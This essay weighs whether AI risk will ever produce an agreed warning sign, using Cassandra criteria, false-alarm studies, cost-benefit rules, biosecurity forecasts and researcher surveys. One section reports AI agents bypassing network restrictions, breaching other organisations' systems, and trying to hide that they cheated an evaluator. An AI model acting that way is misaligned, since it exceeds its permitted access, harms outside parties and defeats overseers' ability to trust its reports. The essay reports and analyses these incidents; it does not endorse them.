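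The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If embarrassment is the obstacle, people need permission to act, and more evidence won't help much. If people take each other's silence as a sign that others know there is no danger, it helps when a few informed people say openly that they are worried. In a 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubted that embarrassment explained as much as he thought. She argued that people often respond to a growing risk without any single alarm.

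People also leave when a fire alarm rings because they have practiced leaving. Companies and governments could likewise agree in advance on what they will do if AI passes a particular test. They might still argue over whether the AI had passed, or change the threshold when it became inconvenient, but they would have to do so in the open.

The argument also gives no date. Suppose a breakthrough has the same 5% chance every year. The expected wait is then 20 years, and it is still 20 years on the day before the breakthrough. A forecaster who says "twenty years" at that point has made no mistake. The lack of an agreed warning sign is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away, but no evidence that it is close.

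### What happened when smoke appeared

The events of 2026 provide a partial test. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

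Some people did react. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Yudkowsky had thought no event would establish that kind of common knowledge.

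People who agreed about the signal still disagreed about how to respond. The Trump administration objected that the United States can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't do soon. It adds that some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet "otherwise seem to live their lives as before."

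Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether respectable researchers could discuss AGI as near, though he allowed that this might change shortly before it arrived. He was closer to the truth in expecting people to keep disagreeing about whether to act. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of major risks expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found less confidence in the authorities among 350 foreign-policy experts. Only 5% expected domestic regulators, courts and similar institutions to keep pace with AI.

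### Recognizing a Cassandra

If no agreed signal is coming, people have to decide which individual warnings deserve attention. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, proposed a method in *Warnings* (2017). They studied people who had correctly predicted disasters and been ignored, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They named such people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and looked for traits in four areas:

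- The warning: it often concerns something that has never happened before, or that sounds outlandish.
- The audience: nobody clearly has responsibility for acting, or the subject is too complex for those who do.
- The person: a proven technical expert who reasons from data, questions received opinion, and is often anxious and abrasive.
- The critics: they have a stake in the existing view, lack expertise in the subject, or say that now is not the time.

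Many of these traits are also common among cranks. Cranks predict unprecedented events, annoy people and meet rejection from established experts. Clarke and Eddy chose cases in which the warning had come true, so they couldn't measure how often the same traits accompany a false one. That comparison decides how useful a trait is:

odds after seeing the trait = odds before × (share of sound warnings with it ÷ share of unsound warnings with it)

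Suppose 5% of warnings are sound, and a trait occurs in 80% of sound warnings and 60% of unsound ones. A warning with that trait has only about a 6.6% chance of being sound. If the trait occurred in only 10% of unsound warnings, the chance would be about 30%.

Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst cited as a Cassandra, foresaw serious trouble at Citigroup in 2007, before the financial crisis. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 or more sizable defaults by American cities and other local borrowers, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but nothing close to that happened. She had the same expertise and temperament both times, so the two warnings would have scored about the same on a checklist of personal traits.

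Clarke and Eddy also applied their method to warnings that were still unresolved in 2017. One concerned a pandemic, which came less than three years later, but public health experts had long expected one, so it didn't test the method's ability to find a lone voice. Another was Yudkowsky's warning about AI, and nobody can say yet whether it was right.

Before an event, their most useful criterion is whether the warner offers data that other people can check. It also helps to see whether critics answer the data or only call the idea absurd. Even these criteria have limits. Szilard's 1934 argument about chain reactions was sound, but it would have looked just as good if no element could sustain one.

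### How often alarms are false

The European Environment Agency (EEA) studied ignored warnings in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two volumes published in 2001 and 2013. The first had 14 case studies, including one on asbestos. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos was harmful, but the European Union agreed to ban it only a century later. The editors also wanted cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to suggest some but found none they thought suitable.

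A collection of ignored warnings is as one-sided as a list of experts' failed predictions. Such a collection shows that ignoring a warning can lead to serious harm, but not how many warnings were rightly ignored.

In 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues searched the literature and interviewed specialists to find false alarms. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, but agreed with that description in only four: the 1976 swine flu scare, the artificial sweetener saccharin, the effect of irradiated food on consumers' health, and a disease of American corn. They concluded that fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precaution.

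The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do harm. After an outbreak at an American army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations when some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

Four in 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that Hansen and colleagues confirmed. It doesn't measure how often warnings are false, because nobody counted all the warnings from which the 88 came. The researchers also required that a regulator had acted, which excluded alarms that the authorities had rightly ignored. Governments have so far restricted AI very little, so most warnings about it couldn't count as false alarms by this test, however wrong they were. Another category was "the jury is still out", and a warning can stay there for decades because it is hard to prove that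 something is harmless. All these choices kept the number low, and researchers less sympathetic to precaution might have sorted the same cases differently.

A better method is to start with a set of warnings and find out what became of them. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) for 31 health warnings publicized between 1948 and 1971, and found that some were true and others were false alarms. But those warnings were about chemicals and radiation, so the share that proved true is a poor guide to the share for AI.

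### When a warning justifies action

Even a warning that is probably false can be worth acting on. The standard rule is to act when

probability of the harm × loss that action would prevent > cost of acting

Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and would prevent 30% of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, or $300 billion. The measure is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above about 0.67%. At 1%, the expected benefit is $3 billion. Someone would be right to act on 100 such warnings, even though they would expect 99 of the disasters not to have happened anyway.

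The rule counts only the loss that an action would prevent, and this can be much less than the total danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an irreversible loss of control over AI as a monthly hazard that adds up to a total *H*, so that

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A worked example from the AI Futures Project uses a 75% probability, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard, *H*, of 1.386. Halving *H* would lower the probability only to 50%. Each gain in capability also adds some hazard, however long the gain takes. Slowing down reduces that part of the hazard only if people use the extra months to make the next model safer.

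The rule's main weakness is that people disagree enormously about the probability. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher estimates. One is about 50%, with no date given, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other is a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. These figures cover different periods and conditions, but adjusting for that is unlikely to reconcile them. The $2 billion measure in the example fails at a probability of 0.38%, while at 10% its expected benefit is 15 times its cost.

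Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgment. A record of forecasts can't easily test that judgment, because estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred can get nearly identical scores. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% gets 0.00000001.

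They recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or low. This is good advice for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better computer security. It doesn't settle the hard cases, because any decision still implies a judgment about the probability, even if nobody states a number. A government that turns down the $2 billion measure purely on cost is acting as though the probability were below 0.67%.

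Officials can still use the rule without agreeing on a probability, by calculating the break-even probability for each measure and counting how many serious estimates exceed it. But the rule doesn't work when someone treats the possible loss as infinite. Any probability above zero would then justify any cost, and the rule would justify opposite policies if AI might also prevent some other catastrophe.

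### A threshold passed years early

Biological risk shows how one of the two claims can be true without the other. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The specialists expected AI to reach that level around 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out.

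The specialists were clearly wrong about the timing. If their other answers were right, the yearly risk had already risen fivefold. But they had tied that increase to a written test, and causing an epidemic requires succeeding at practical work.

Hong and colleagues tested practical work directly in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from mid-2025. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On individual tasks, the AI group did slightly better overall. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

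That range includes both no help and more than a doubling, so the trial is evidence against a very large effect but can't rule out a moderate one. The trial also tested novices, and people with some training might benefit more. Newer models have replaced the ones it used. Still, the trial is more direct evidence about harm than the test score is. A reader who learned only that AI had passed the threshold five years early would probably overestimate the danger.

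Whether this disagreement changes the decision depends on what the safeguards cost. The specialists thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA could bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that would prevent an expected 1,100 deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round figure near those that US agencies use, the benefit is $11 billion a year. Someone persuaded by the trial that AI adds only a tenth as much risk would estimate the benefit at $1.1 billion a year. Safeguards costing $500 million a year are worthwhile on either estimate, but safeguards costing $5 billion a year are worthwhile only on the specialists' estimate.

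### Who is warning, and why

Many recent warnings come from people who build AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether such calls are "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

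Leaders of AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. Warnings can make their products sound powerful, and strict rules can burden small competitors more than large companies. A slowdown that binds every company would also let the leading ones save money without losing their lead. But warnings may also drive away customers and invite regulation, so we can't tell from these interests alone whether the leaders overstate or understate the danger. The same problem applies to Anthropic's claims about its own pace.

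Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. If the company does this, outsiders will be able to check more of what it says, though its heavy redactions to METR's report are a reason to reserve judgment.

Leaders who keep building AI may still believe their own warnings, though critics sometimes say they would stop if they did. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down but fear that if it slows alone, a rival will take its place and the danger will remain. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" of this kind on companies and countries. Its signers may be sincere and still be wrong about the danger. It asks for the ability to slow progress later, so the number of signers doesn't show how many want to slow down now.

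People outside the companies have fewer of these interests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are weak evidence about extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely by 2030. The risks surely overlap, which lowers that figure, but the absence of any catastrophe by then would still be evidence against the panel's estimates.

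In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* These results are compatible because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

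Researchers' views on the pace of AI development may be changing. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the London team's survey, taken in summer 2024, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey from autumn 2026 in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

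The three surveys asked different questions of different people, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Worried researchers may also be more willing to take part. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. She also objected that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

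Still, a majority in favor of slowing down deserves some weight, because most AI researchers gain from rapid growth in their field. It shows that many well-informed people think reducing the danger is worth some sacrifice. But a person can favor a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, a 50% risk, or a fear of losing their job, so the survey can't provide the probability needed to apply the rule for acting.
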